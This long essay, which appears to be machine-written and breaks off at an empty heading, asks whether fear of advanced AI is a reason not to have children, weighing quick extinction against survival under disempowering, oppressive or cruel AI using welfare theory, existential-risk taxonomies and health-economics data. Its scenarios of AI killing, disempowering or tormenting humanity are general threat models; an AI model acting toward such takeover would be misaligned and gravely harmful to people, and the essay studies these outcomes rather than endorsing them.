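# Early death or a life of suffering: how two possible outcomes of advanced AI bear on having children

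## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go badly for humanity ask whether it is right to have a child now. The question belongs to procreative ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with whether and when people may create new people. Couples have asked the same question because of hereditary illness, nuclear war and climate change. With AI, people fear two outcomes. One is quick extinction, in which every human dies within a short time and a child born now has an ordinary life but dies young. The other is survival, for years or much longer, in conditions so bad that people's lives may contain more bad than good. A would-be parent who considers only extinction may well reach a different answer from one who considers survival in such conditions.

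### Two answers from one forum

Members of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, have given both answers. In a thread about whether to have a baby in 2024, one contributor advised anyone who would have wanted a child without the recent progress in AI to go ahead. The contributor reasoned that nobody knows when AI will overtake people, and that it could take decades. If researchers solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want) and something like utopia follows, having children is great. If they fail and AI kills everyone soon after it surpasses humans, as the forum's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expects, then "it doesn't really matter" whether one had children. The contributor therefore called having a child "basically a freeroll", a poker term for a hand that a player can win but cannot lose.

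This reasoning is appealing partly because it needs no probabilities. Decision theorists call it a dominance argument, which favors an option that does at least as well as the other however the world turns out. Since people disagree widely about when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do, an argument that works on every forecast would be useful. But it works only if the list of outcomes is complete. The contributor noticed a gap, adding that "of course there are intermediate outcomes" and that it was hard to find probable worlds in which having children would be a really bad idea. The contributor says nothing more about the possibility of surviving in terrible conditions.

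Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), a blog post, encourages people who fear AI to go on living normal lives, and counts having children among the choices that keep their value across many possible futures. In a 2023 comment on the post, one reader described a strong aversion to having children, because a child might suffer unimaginably. The commenter granted that the child might instead live for billions of years in utopia, but thought the chance of a horrendous life too large to ignore. Another reader was puzzled that people had marked their agreement with the comment, because they understood the forum's consensus to be that futures in which people now alive suffer to the utmost are very unlikely.

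Both writers think AI might bring utopia and might go disastrously wrong. They disagree about whether a prospective parent should take seriously the possibility that the child will have a terrible life. If the parent should, however unlikely that outcome is, the dominance argument fails, because having the child could turn out worse than not having one. Having the child may still be a good bet, even a very good one, but its defenders then have to argue about how likely a terrible life is and how bad it would be, which the freeroll reasoning seemed to make unnecessary.

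Julia Wise, a mother who expects large changes from AI, makes a similar argument to the freeroll answer but is more explicit about the outcome it leaves out. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she judges that another 5, 10 or 20 years would still be very worthwhile for her children. She adds that this assumes the worst case is death and not some kind of dystopia, and that she has not properly thought through the ethics of a dystopia.

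Readers in the LessWrong thread also challenged the claim that a child makes no difference if everyone dies quickly. One pointed out that parents who expect their child to die may live with far more anguish than they would have felt for themselves alone. Another thought it obvious that the death might matter to the child. Both objections concern extinction, and someone could accept them without considering survival in terrible conditions.

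### Why the question reached a wider public

For years people had such exchanges mostly on forums and inside the AI industry. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that the developers of AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that he feared a later system able to improve itself faster than people could supervise it, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits,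 Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports. Many people in the industry still thought he was wrong. Some saw the resignation as part of a plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies, as Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* recounts. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* described the belief that AI will end humanity as a fringe opinion among industry experts. It also reports that two parents approached a congressman at his daughter's field hockey game that week to ask him what was going on. By the end of the month CNN was running Shammas's *Parents confront a new fear* (2026). Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of the same story, mentions parents who wrote online that they felt guilty for having brought a child into this world.

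Coxon and the colleagues who backed him wrote almost entirely about death. Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and the words in brackets are about as close as the three came to describing a future that people survive but wish they had not had to live through. Other people feared a wider range of outcomes. In *is the ai timeline too short to have children*, a prospective parent asks whether the children will suffer if AI kills everyone, and so worries about how they would die as well as when. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira talks on his podcast with two former Hollywood producers about having children, and one of them expects AI to cost lives without wiping humanity out. Anyone who expects that has to ask what life would be like for the survivors.

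### Lifetime welfare and the zero level

Comparing a short life with a bad one is easier with a measure that applies to both. Philosophers use "welfare" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. A life can be admirable or useful to others and still go badly for the person living it. Lifetime welfare is how good or bad a whole life is for that person.

The simplest way to judge a whole life is to score each year and add up the scores. If an ordinary good year counts +1, to use invented numbers, a child who has twelve such years and then dies in a quick extinction has a lifetime total of +12. That is far below the +80 of a long and good life, but above zero. A child who has the same twelve years and then forty years at −1 ends with −28. If those forty years are milder, at −0.2 each, the total is +4, so the life is slightly good overall even though more than three quarters of it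 is spent in conditions that are bad on balance. Whether a life that includes terrible conditions is good or bad for the person living it therefore depends on how bad the conditions are, how long they last and how much good came first.

J. David Velleman argued in "Well-Being and Time" (1991) that a life's value depends on its shape as well as on the total of its good and bad periods. He compared a life that begins badly and steadily improves with one that begins well and steadily declines, where the good and bad periods are equal in amount, and held that the improving life is better. If he is right, survival in terrible conditions looks somewhat worse than the total alone suggests, because a child born shortly before conditions became terrible would have the good years first.

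The zero level is the point on this scale at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Most decisions don't depend on where zero lies. A doctor choosing between two treatments, for example, only needs to know which will leave the patient better off. But for someone deciding whether to have a child, the alternative to the child's life is no life, and the absence of a life has no score on the scale. It therefore matters whether the child's life is likely to be above or below zero. A life that is unconscious from start to finish, with nothing good or bad in it, gives a rough idea of the zero level, and so does a life in which much good and much bad balance exactly. Zero is far below the average life, so a life can disappoint the parents' hopes in almost every respect and still be well above zero for the child.

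Where exactly it falls depends on what makes a life good. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted the main theories into three families, and philosophers still use his sorting. An imaginary case shows how they differ. Suppose that AI systems keep humanity fed, healthy and entertained but give it no say in anything important. This would be a form of disempowerment, the loss of human control over the future, which can happen whether or not anyone dies or suffers.

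Hedonists hold that only pleasant experience is good for people and only unpleasant experience is bad for them. A life is at zero when the two cancel out. On this view, the kept population lives above zero, perhaps well above it. The difficulty is deciding how many pleasant days make up for one day of severe suffering. Hedonists who give the worst suffering extra weight will place more lives below zero than those who weigh all experience evenly.

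For desire theorists, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Zero is the point where satisfied and frustrated desires balance, with stronger desires counting for more. In the kept population, grandparents who remember running their own affairs would want that back and would not get it, while their grandchildren might want only what they have. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such contentment should count in full when people want little because little was on offer. Christoph Fehige has argued for a much stricter version of the theory, in which satisfying a desire only removes a frustration, so someone who gets everything they want is no better off than if they had never wanted anything. Zero is then the best a life can score, and almost every actual life falls below it, with or without AI.

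Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The list usually includes knowledge, friendship, achievement and freedom. On this view, how well the kept population's lives go depends on whether being unfree is merely the absence of a good or is bad in its own right. If it is merely the absence of a good, these people have worse lives than free people but are probably still above zero. If it is bad in its own right, a comfortable captivity could fall below zero even with nobody in pain.

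The three families of theories mostly agree about extreme cases. If people are in severe and lasting distress, want it to end and have lost everything they care about, those years are bad for them under all three. The theories disagree about the many cases in between, which include some of the futures that people fear from AI.

### Creating someone is unlike harming someone

On the usual understanding, a harm leaves its victim worse off than they would otherwise have been. A careless driver harms a pedestrian because the pedestrian would otherwise have been uninjured. It is harder to explain how parents could harm a child by bringing it into a life below zero. If they had decided against having the child, the child would never have existed, so it is hard to say whom their choice made worse off.

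Philosophers have responded to this problem in several ways. Some give non-existence a value of zero for the person who might have existed, so that the life of −28 in the example above counts as a loss of 28. Critics ask how anything can have a value, even zero, for someone who never exists. Parfit suggested, more cautiously, that causing someone to exist can be good or bad for them, although not better or worse for them than never existing. Others revise the idea of harm, so that putting a person into a bad enough condition harms them whatever would have happened otherwise. These disputes matter less for the worst lives, because hardly anyone thinks that parents may knowingly create a child whose life will be dreadful and defend this by saying that the child has no earlier state to compare it with.

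A child who dies at twelve suffers a serious loss, because she would otherwise have lived for decades more, but nobody loses those decades if the child is never conceived. The prospect of an early death may still be relevant to the decision to have a child, but we cannot establish this just by pointing out that death is bad for people who already exist. The difference between misery and happiness raises a similar difficulty. Many people believe that a child's expected misery is a reason not to create the child, while expected happiness is no reason to create one. Philosophers call this view the procreation asymmetry.

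Some couples think of waiting a few years to see how AI turns out before having a child. If they wait, they will almost certainly have a different child from the one they would have had earlier, because the child will come from a different egg and sperm. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Waiting may still be sensible, since the later child may have better prospects than the earlier one would have had. But it does not spare any particular child anything, and the couple cannot say that they waited for the sake of the child they eventually have.

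### A life worth starting and a life worth continuing

A life "worth living" can mean a life worth starting or a life worth continuing, a distinction the philosopher David Benatar drew in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). A life is worth starting if it is good enough that creating the person who will live it is not objectionable for that person's sake. A life is worth continuing if the person already living it has reason to go on with it. Benatar argued that the two call for different standards. He observed that hardly anyone thinks lacking a limb makes a life not worth continuing, yet many of the same people think it better not to create someone who will lack one.

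The example is weaker than he needs. Prospective parents who hope for a child with all its limbs are usually comparing one possible child with another, so their preference is little evidence of whether they would rather have no child than a child with a disability. Many disabled people would also reject the suggestion that lives like theirs may not be worth starting. But the distinction does not depend on the example. The first question concerns a whole life, and the second only what lies ahead from today. The first also arises before conception, when there is nobody whose interests the decision could set back, while the second concerns a person who already has friends, habits and plans, and whom other people love.

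Benatar concluded that no life is worth starting, because every life contains some bad and nobody would miss the good if the life never started. Few philosophers agree. People who reject his conclusion but keep the distinction disagree about how good a life must be to be worth starting. Some set the bar at the zero level, while others set it higher because they think parents owe a child more than a life that is barely good on balance. Parents also can't know in advance how good a child's life will be. They choose a prospect whose possible results include a good life, a short one and a terrible one, and that prospect can be worth taking or not worth taking before anyone knows which result will follow.

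The distinction also explains why a reason against creating someone is not a reason for a living person to die. The argument for not having a child relies on the fact that if the child never exists, nobody goes without anything. But a living person who died would lose their attachments, their hopes and the good days still to come, and other people would grieve for them. What AI will bring is also deeply uncertain, and the future someone dreads may never arrive. That dread can still be very hard to bear. Many countries have crisis lines open day and night for people thinking about ending their lives, and nobody has to settle a question about philosophy or AI before calling one.

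The same reasoning applies to children already born. Parents who decide against another child because of AI can still be wholly glad of the son or daughter they have, without contradicting themselves. They have not concluded that this child would be better off never having lived, let alone that the child's life is not worth continuing.

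## What separates a quick end from survival in terrible conditions

Researchers have spent more than twenty years classifying the ways humanity's future could go badly, and people who discuss AI and children often borrow their terms, such as "existential risk," "unrecoverable dystopia" and "s-risk." The researchers wanted to know which dangers humanity should work hardest to prevent, so they compared outcomes by how much good would be lost, or how much suffering would occur, over the whole future. A prospective parent is asking about one life, which on ordinary assumptions will last about a century at most. Outcomes that the researchers group together can be entirely different for a child, and a disaster too small to affect their comparison can still ruin a child's life.

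### Terms made for humanity as a whole

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He uses "potential" to mean everything that people and their descendants might achieve and enjoy, possibly for millions of years. An AI that killed everyone would destroy that potential, and so would a world government that kept people poor and powerless forever.

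Bostrom arrived at the definition by grading risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it destroys them or cripples them for good. He counted both a fatal car crash and a life sentence in prison as terminal for one person. An existential risk is terminal for humanity. He classed a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he noted that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted peoples.

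*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticizes this scheme because genocide can never count as existential under it, since genocide destroys a people but leaves the species alive. Bostrom had already written that endurable disasters may be extremely horrible and that he did not mean to call them acceptable. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks him callous, but the label "endurable" still gives a parent no reassurance, because it describes humanity's prospects and the child may be one of the people who do not recover.

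Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced the grade "terminal" with "crushing", which covers both death and a lasting, drastic fall in quality of life. So a child who dies without warning and one who lives for sixty years in misery get the same grade. In a note, he allowed that some states may be much worse than death and that one could add a further grade, "hellish", for them, but he did not pursue the idea. The omission mattered little for his purpose, because a permanently ruined future may waste about as much potential as no future at all. But it matters to someone deciding whether to have a child, because whether the child's life could be much worse than death is the point in dispute.

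People who survive an existential catastrophe are not necessarily miserable. Bostrom counted a permanent halt to progress somewhat above today's level as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach most of its potential. A child in that world might live as well as a fortunate child does now. He also included futures in which humanity has the most advanced technology possible but uses it badly. These range from a few people scraping by in a wrecked environment to vast numbers of very happy beings who lack something else that matters greatly.

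In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) used the narrower term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a world where civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he gave the example of a totalitarian regime that gains global power and enslaves people. But Ord also recognizes dystopias that most of their inhabitants want, and people could be quite content in one of those. It would still be a dystopia because it falls far short of what humanity might have had. The phrase "little or no value" also doesn't cover futures with negative value, and the futures that would-be parents fear most may be well below zero.

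In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected to grouping vast suffering with extinction. They proposed a separate category, suffering risks or s-risks, for events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". They count an amount as significant if it is large compared with the future suffering that people can expect and could do something about. They think that amount may be enormous, because a civilization that spread through space could contain far more minds than have ever lived.

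An s-risk can therefore occur in a future that is good for almost everyone. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. With one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, a child placed at random in that future would have far better odds of happiness than any child has today. The concept of s-risk corrects Bostrom's omission of suffering, but it is defined by the total amount of suffering rather than each person's share.

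### Going extinct and being extinct

A person can dread a painful death but not the thought of no longer existing, or the other way round. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, draws a similar distinction for the species between going extinct, the process by which the last people die, and being extinct, the condition that follows. Torres is skeptical of predictions that AI will kill everyone, but has used the distinction to ask how bad that would be.

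Torres imagines three ways a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It could kill everyone over a week, kill everyone instantly without pain or warning, or persuade people everywhere that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. A child born today would die young in the first two cases but could reach old age in the third.

Some philosophers, including Torres with some qualifications, think human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Others think being extinct is a further loss, often a far greater one, because there would be no later generations and no more music, science or friendship. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first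 war.

For a child born shortly before such a war, the two wars are nearly the same, because she will almost certainly die in either. If she is the one person in a hundred who survives the lesser war, she will grow up bereaved in a ruined world, and that life could be worse for her than an early death. The lesser war might then be the worse one for her, even though it matters far less to the history of humanity. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too young. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them, which may be enormously important but is not something a child who dies will experience.

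A parent thinking only of the child's sake can therefore almost entirely ignore the state of being extinct. Desire theorists may see an exception. If events after death can frustrate a person's desires, a novelist who hoped for readers in later centuries loses something when there are no more readers, but young children have few hopes of that kind.

People may also suffer from knowing that nobody will come after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many would become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value. Benatar, who holds that procreation is normally wrong, thought the last generation might be so miserable that creating some new people to slow the decline could be justified. These are harms of going extinct, since living people suffer them, and they take time to develop. Someone growing old in Torres's dwindling world could suffer them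 badly, but a child who died without warning would not.

Philosophers also disagree about what would count as human extinction. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so an AI that killed every human being and took our place could count as humanity's continuation. Mogensen asks whether computer copies of human minds, with psychologies much like ours, should count as human. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that humanity will die out eventually because the universe will not support life forever, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. These questions affect how much value the future contains, but not what happens to a child who is alive when the AI acts.

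### The outcomes as one child would live them

The table below sorts the outcomes by what a child born now would experience, regardless of how likely each outcome is.

| Outcome | Length of life | Quality of life | Possibility of recovery or escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless sudden death | Ends at whatever age the child has reached | Ordinary until the end | None, but there is no period of suffering to escape |
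| Slow or violent collapse | Months to decades after the collapse begins | Falls, perhaps steeply, with fear, loss and scarcity | Good if survivors can rebuild within the child's lifetime, none if the collapse ends in extinction |
| Disempowerment in comfort | Normal or longer | Comfortable, with more or less personal freedom | People cannot insist on a change, so the comfort lasts only as long as the AI systems provide it |
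| Poverty or oppression under a lasting AI-backed regime | Normal or shortened | Poor to terrible, depending partly on the person's position | Small if the regime is global, better if people can leave |
| Deliberate or careless infliction of suffering | Unknown, and perhaps under someone else's control | The worst of the five | Depends on whether whoever is responsible stops |

Quick extinction in its purest form is sudden and painless, but a real extinction would probably involve some fear and pain. How bad it is then depends greatly on the time between the end of ordinary life and death. Suppose again that a good year counts +1, and that the last days are fifty times as bad as ordinary days are good. A child who has twelve good years and then one such week ends with a total of about +11. If those conditions last a year, the total is −38. Anyone who thinks the worst suffering cannot be added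 up like this will want a different calculation, but the length of the bad period will matter in theirs too. No exact point separates a quick end from a slow one. A week of terror after a happy childhood clearly belongs with quick extinction, while ten years of hunger and fear are more like survival in terrible conditions, even if everyone is dead at the end.

A collapse could lead to either outcome. Torres describes an AI that attacks with drones and engineered diseases while it undermines farming, finance and government. Ord told Fitch about a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild and must live as foragers. Humans foraged for most of our species' history, and it would be rash to assume that their lives were bad. The people who lived through the collapse might well suffer most, because they would lose their families and everything they relied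 on. A child born a few years before it could therefore have a worse life than her grandchildren, who would have known only foraging.

Ord compares a disempowered humanity, one that has lost control over its future, to chimpanzees, an intelligent species whose fate now depends on what humans do. Chimpanzees' lives vary widely. One may live in a well-run sanctuary, another in a laboratory and a third in a shrinking forest, and none of them has any say in it. Similarly, if we knew that humans would be disempowered, we would know who would make the decisions but not how well people would live.

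Humanity's control of its future is also different from a person's control of her own life. Most people today have no noticeable influence on where humanity is heading, yet many live well. They choose their friends and their work, argue with their neighbors, and move away if they dislike a place. If AI systems took over the government of the world but left these freedoms alone, a child might hardly notice, even though it would be one of the largest changes in history. She would notice every day if the systems also decided where she could live and whom she could meet. Even in the comfortable case, people could not stop the arrangement from getting worse, so a child's good life would depend on the systems continuing to treat people well.

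How bad a whole life would be under an oppressive regime depends largely on the chance of recovery. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and chemical control of people's minds could make a government impossible to overthrow. Even then, the people the regime favored would live better than those it persecuted. Parents could not know in advance which group their child would be in, and the child might move from one to the other.

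DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that someone causes on purpose, suffering that is a side effect of a large project, and suffering that arises without anyone's involvement. An AI indifferent to people might hurt them only because they were in its way or useful to it. Deliberate harm might come from a cruel ruler, or from one side in a conflict that threatens suffering to force the other to give in. Both kinds of harm could be equally bad for the person at the time, but they might end differently. Incidental harm may stop when the project no longer needs what caused it, and a threat may lose its point once the conflict is over, but someone who wants another person to suffer has no such reason to stop. Most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples of suffering from indifferent AI concern minds that the AI would create for its own work, such as robot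 workers or the inhabitants of scientific simulations, rather than children born in this decade.

A person may also live through more than one of these outcomes. A child could grow up in comfort under AI systems that later become oppressive, or survive a collapse and see the world recover.

### Where the labels mislead

Because s-risk is about total suffering, an s-risk could come about while human children lived well, since its victims could all be animals or digital minds. Althaus and Gloor point to factory farming as a case where technology has greatly increased the suffering that humans cause to animals, and many children have good lives in the same world. A parent may object morally to bringing someone into a civilization that depends on such suffering, and may worry about the child's part in it. Those are serious concerns, but they are not reasons to expect the child's own life to go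 badly. Similarly, a thousand planets exactly like ours would contain a thousand times the suffering and, as one LessWrong commenter observed, would count as an s-risk on common definitions, but no child on any of them would be worse off than a child here.

The opposite mistake, assuming that a future would be bearable because it is not an s-risk, is more dangerous for a parent. Suppose an AI-backed regime made all eight billion people on Earth miserable for a century, which would amount to nearly a trillion years of misery. If each of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example were unhappy for just one year, their total would be about twelve trillion times larger. A researcher who expects suffering on that scale might well decide that the regime was not an s-risk. If the regime fell after a century and humanity recovered, it would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's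 definition either, even though a child born under it would have known only misery.

A much smaller regime could do the same to the children within its borders. Some writers on existential risk cite North Korea as a possible example of a stable but local dystopia. So someone who hears that experts think s-risks are very unlikely has learned little about the chance of a harsh dictatorship, a long war or a famine, any of which could matter more to one child.

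### What a prospective parent needs to know

To judge an outcome for the child's sake, a parent needs to know how many ordinary years would come first, how bad conditions would then become, how long they would last within the child's lifetime, and whether the child could escape or live to see them improve. Most of what interests researchers is irrelevant to this judgment, including the number of other victims and the value of the centuries humanity would lose. The scale of a disaster still matters because it affects the child's chance of being among the victims. Luck, money or a move abroad may spare the child if conditions are terrible only in some places, but moving won't help if they are terrible everywhere.

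Permanence also matters differently from the child's point of view. Suppose a girl has twelve good years before an oppressive regime takes power, with each good year counting +1 and each year under the regime −1. If the regime falls after twenty years and she then has forty good years, her total is +32. If it lasts for the remaining sixty years of her life, her total is −48. For Bostrom and Ord, nearly everything depends on whether the regime then falls the day after her death or rules for another million years, but this makes no difference to her total.

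That holds only if she has an ordinary lifespan. Some people who hope for a good outcome expect AI to lengthen life enormously. But a parent who counts a very long life among the possible benefits has to accept that the same technology could prolong a bad one. In a quick extinction, a child would lose at most the years she would otherwise have had. If people can live indefinitely, her suffering in terrible conditions would have no such limit, and whether a regime is permanent would matter as much to her as it does to humanity.

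## Whether terrible conditions make a life worse than none

The prospect of a life in terrible conditions is a stronger reason against creating someone than the prospect of an early death only if such a life can be worse than never existing. No one has lived under a hostile AI, so the available evidence is about illness, disability, captivity and poverty. People who imagine a severe condition often rate it as worse than being dead, but people who live with it often report that they are happy.

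### How health economists value states worse than death

Health economists compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, so they rate states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Many use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients choose one of five levels of severity for each area, which makes 3,125 possible states.

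Researchers measure how bad a health state is with a method called the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living in the state for ten years and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the two seem equally good. If six healthy years seem as good as ten years in the state, its value is 6/10, or 0.6. But a person who would rather die at once than live those ten years will give up every healthy year offered, so the method cannot measure how far below zero the state's value is.

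Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a version of the method for health states that people consider worse than death. They put ten years of full health (the "lead time") before the ten bad years and asked how many healthy years, *x*, would be as good as that twenty-year life. The value of the state is (*x* − 10)/10. Someone who answers four would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state scores −0.6. Someone who would rather die now than live the twenty years scores it −1, the lowest value this method allows, which means that each bad year cancels one year of full health.

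A person who thinks no amount of good health could make up for the bad years also scores −1, so the method cannot measure the worst suffering. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, points out that researchers have not agreed on how low the values should go. The variant also assumes that a bad period is equally bad whatever came before it. Anyone who thinks the order of good and bad periods in a life matters will doubt that assumption.

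Janssen and colleagues tried the method on 121 people in Rotterdam. The worst of their ten states combined extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression with being unable to walk about or carry on usual activities. Its average value was −0.104, just below zero, but many answers clustered at 0 and many at −1. In *A new method for valuing health*, 76 people chose repeatedly between ten years in a poor state of health and dying immediately. Eighteen never chose death, even over the worst state, and fourteen of those could not think of any health problem that would change their minds. Two people chose death every time.

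*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) used the same method in interviews with 1,200 adults and estimated a value for every state. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, adopted these values from 27 August 2026. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) puts the worst state at −0.567. It applied the values to a 2017 survey of adults in private households and found that 1.2 percent were in states below zero. The survey did not cover care homes and other institutions, where severe ill health is probably more common.

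Taken literally, the new values imply that twelve years of full health would balance about 21 years in the worst state. An earlier set of values for England put that state at −0.285, which would make the figure about 42 years. Reviewers criticized some of the interviews behind the earlier set, though others dispute their criticisms. The two sets also treat severe pain differently, which explains most of the difference in their scores for people in very bad health. These numbers can support the claim that some states fall below zero, but they depend too much on the method to show whether a life is worse than none when its good and bad years nearly balance.

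### What seriously ill patients said they feared

Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern (2016) asked people who had more reason than most to have thought about the question. They interviewed 180 patients aged 60 or over in a Philadelphia hospital, all with serious illnesses such as advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. The patients rated various conditions on a five-point scale from "much better than death" to "worse than death". As HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports, 68.9 percent rated incontinence as equal to death or worse, 67.2 percent gave that rating to needing a breathing tube, and 53.9 percent gave it to needing care around the clock. They did not reject every serious limitation. Fewer than 5 percent thought that being in a wheelchair was worse than death, and more than three quarters thought that constant moderate pain was better than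 death, according to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*

Those high percentages include patients who rated a condition "neither better nor worse than death", so the share who rated it worse than death is smaller. Rubin herself warned against reading the answers literally in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a blog post for CHIBE, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they were rating. When people think about a single problem, they tend to forget everything else that would fill their days, and they often underestimate how well they would adapt. She still thought doctors should take the answers seriously, because so many patients regarded the loss of control as intolerable.

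People may also prefer death for reasons that have little to do with how good their own lives would be. In *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana, some of whom preferred death partly to spare their families the expense of looking after them. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports that 50 elderly people's views about which states were worse than death were only moderately stable when researchers questioned them twice, 5 to 16 months apart.

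### How people in such states judge their own lives

Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, compared these outside judgments with the opinions of people living in those states. Among 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over, they found 115 whose health scored below zero on an older set of UK values. About 45 percent of them said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15 percent were very dissatisfied with their lives. The older values identified people who were doing worse than others, but seem to have set zero too high for many of them.

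Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why so many people with serious disabilities report a good life when outsiders would expect a poor one. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Whether people described their lives as good or poor depended less on the impairment than on whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit and had harmonious relationships. "Paradox" may be the wrong word, because if welfare depends mainly on such things, outsiders who look only at the impairment will misjudge it.

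Locked-in syndrome is a harder test. People with this condition are fully conscious but almost completely paralyzed and unable to speak, usually after a stroke, and many communicate by moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and asked them to rate their present well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 people in the final analysis, the researchers classed the 47 who gave a rating of zero or above as happy and the other 18 as unhappy. The median rating was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the unhappy group.

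Those 65 people may well have been doing better than the rest. Seventy-seven of the 168 people invited never replied, and the researchers excluded another 26 because their answers were incomplete. The share of those invited who were happy could range from 28 percent, if all 103 people outside the analysis were unhappy, to 89 percent, if they were all happy. The true figure is presumably somewhere between, but Bruno and colleagues thought that most of the likely biases made the results look too good. The 26 with incomplete answers had more physical pain than the 65, and people who belong to a patients' association may have more company than other patients.

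The ratings also don't measure how far a life is from the zero level. A rating of 0 means the present is halfway between the best and worst times a person remembers, and for someone whose worst time was mild, that midpoint could be well above the zero level. Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile with the reported happiness. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, but only four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia said they wished for it.

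Patients seem to become happier with time. People who had been locked in for longer were happier, although this could partly be because unhappy patients die sooner. Rousseau and colleagues surveyed 67 patients in 2007 and 39 of them again in 2013. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 percent of the 39 reported a stable or improved quality of life. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that patients' psychological well-being was generally reasonable and that carers tended to underrate it. In the studies that covered suicide or euthanasia, between 27 and 68 percent of patients had thought about one or the other. Bruno and colleagues wanted newly affected patients who wish to die to be told that they have a high chance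 of regaining a happy life.

### Where adaptation may fail

Benatar distrusts almost all such reports. In his view, people remember good things more readily than bad ones, get used to misfortune and compare themselves with others who are no better off, so they think their lives are better than they are. These biases may well explain some of the ratings. But adapting to misfortune can improve a person's life as well as their opinion of it. Someone who has learned to enjoy conversing through eye movements really does enjoy it, and a hedonist has to count that enjoyment in full.

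Severe pain differs from the loss of an ability because it keeps interrupting whatever else a person turns to. Someone who can no longer run can stop wanting to, come to care more about music or friends, and after a while may rarely think about running. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 percent of 51 patients reported pain that affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking. People can live well with a good deal of pain, and most of Rubin's patients expected that they could bear moderate pain. But the research on disability does not show that people adapt to severe pain that never lets up, and those in the most pain are the least likely to complete a questionnaire about happiness.

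Adaptation also depends on support. Most of the people in Bruno and colleagues' survey lived at home, most had a partner, and 82 percent were comfortable with their personal relationships. An oppressive regime might take these things away. In *Does context matter?*, UK respondents rated 12.2 percent of health states as worse than death when given no context, and 24.6 percent when asked to imagine having three months to live and limited support.

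### What survivors can tell us

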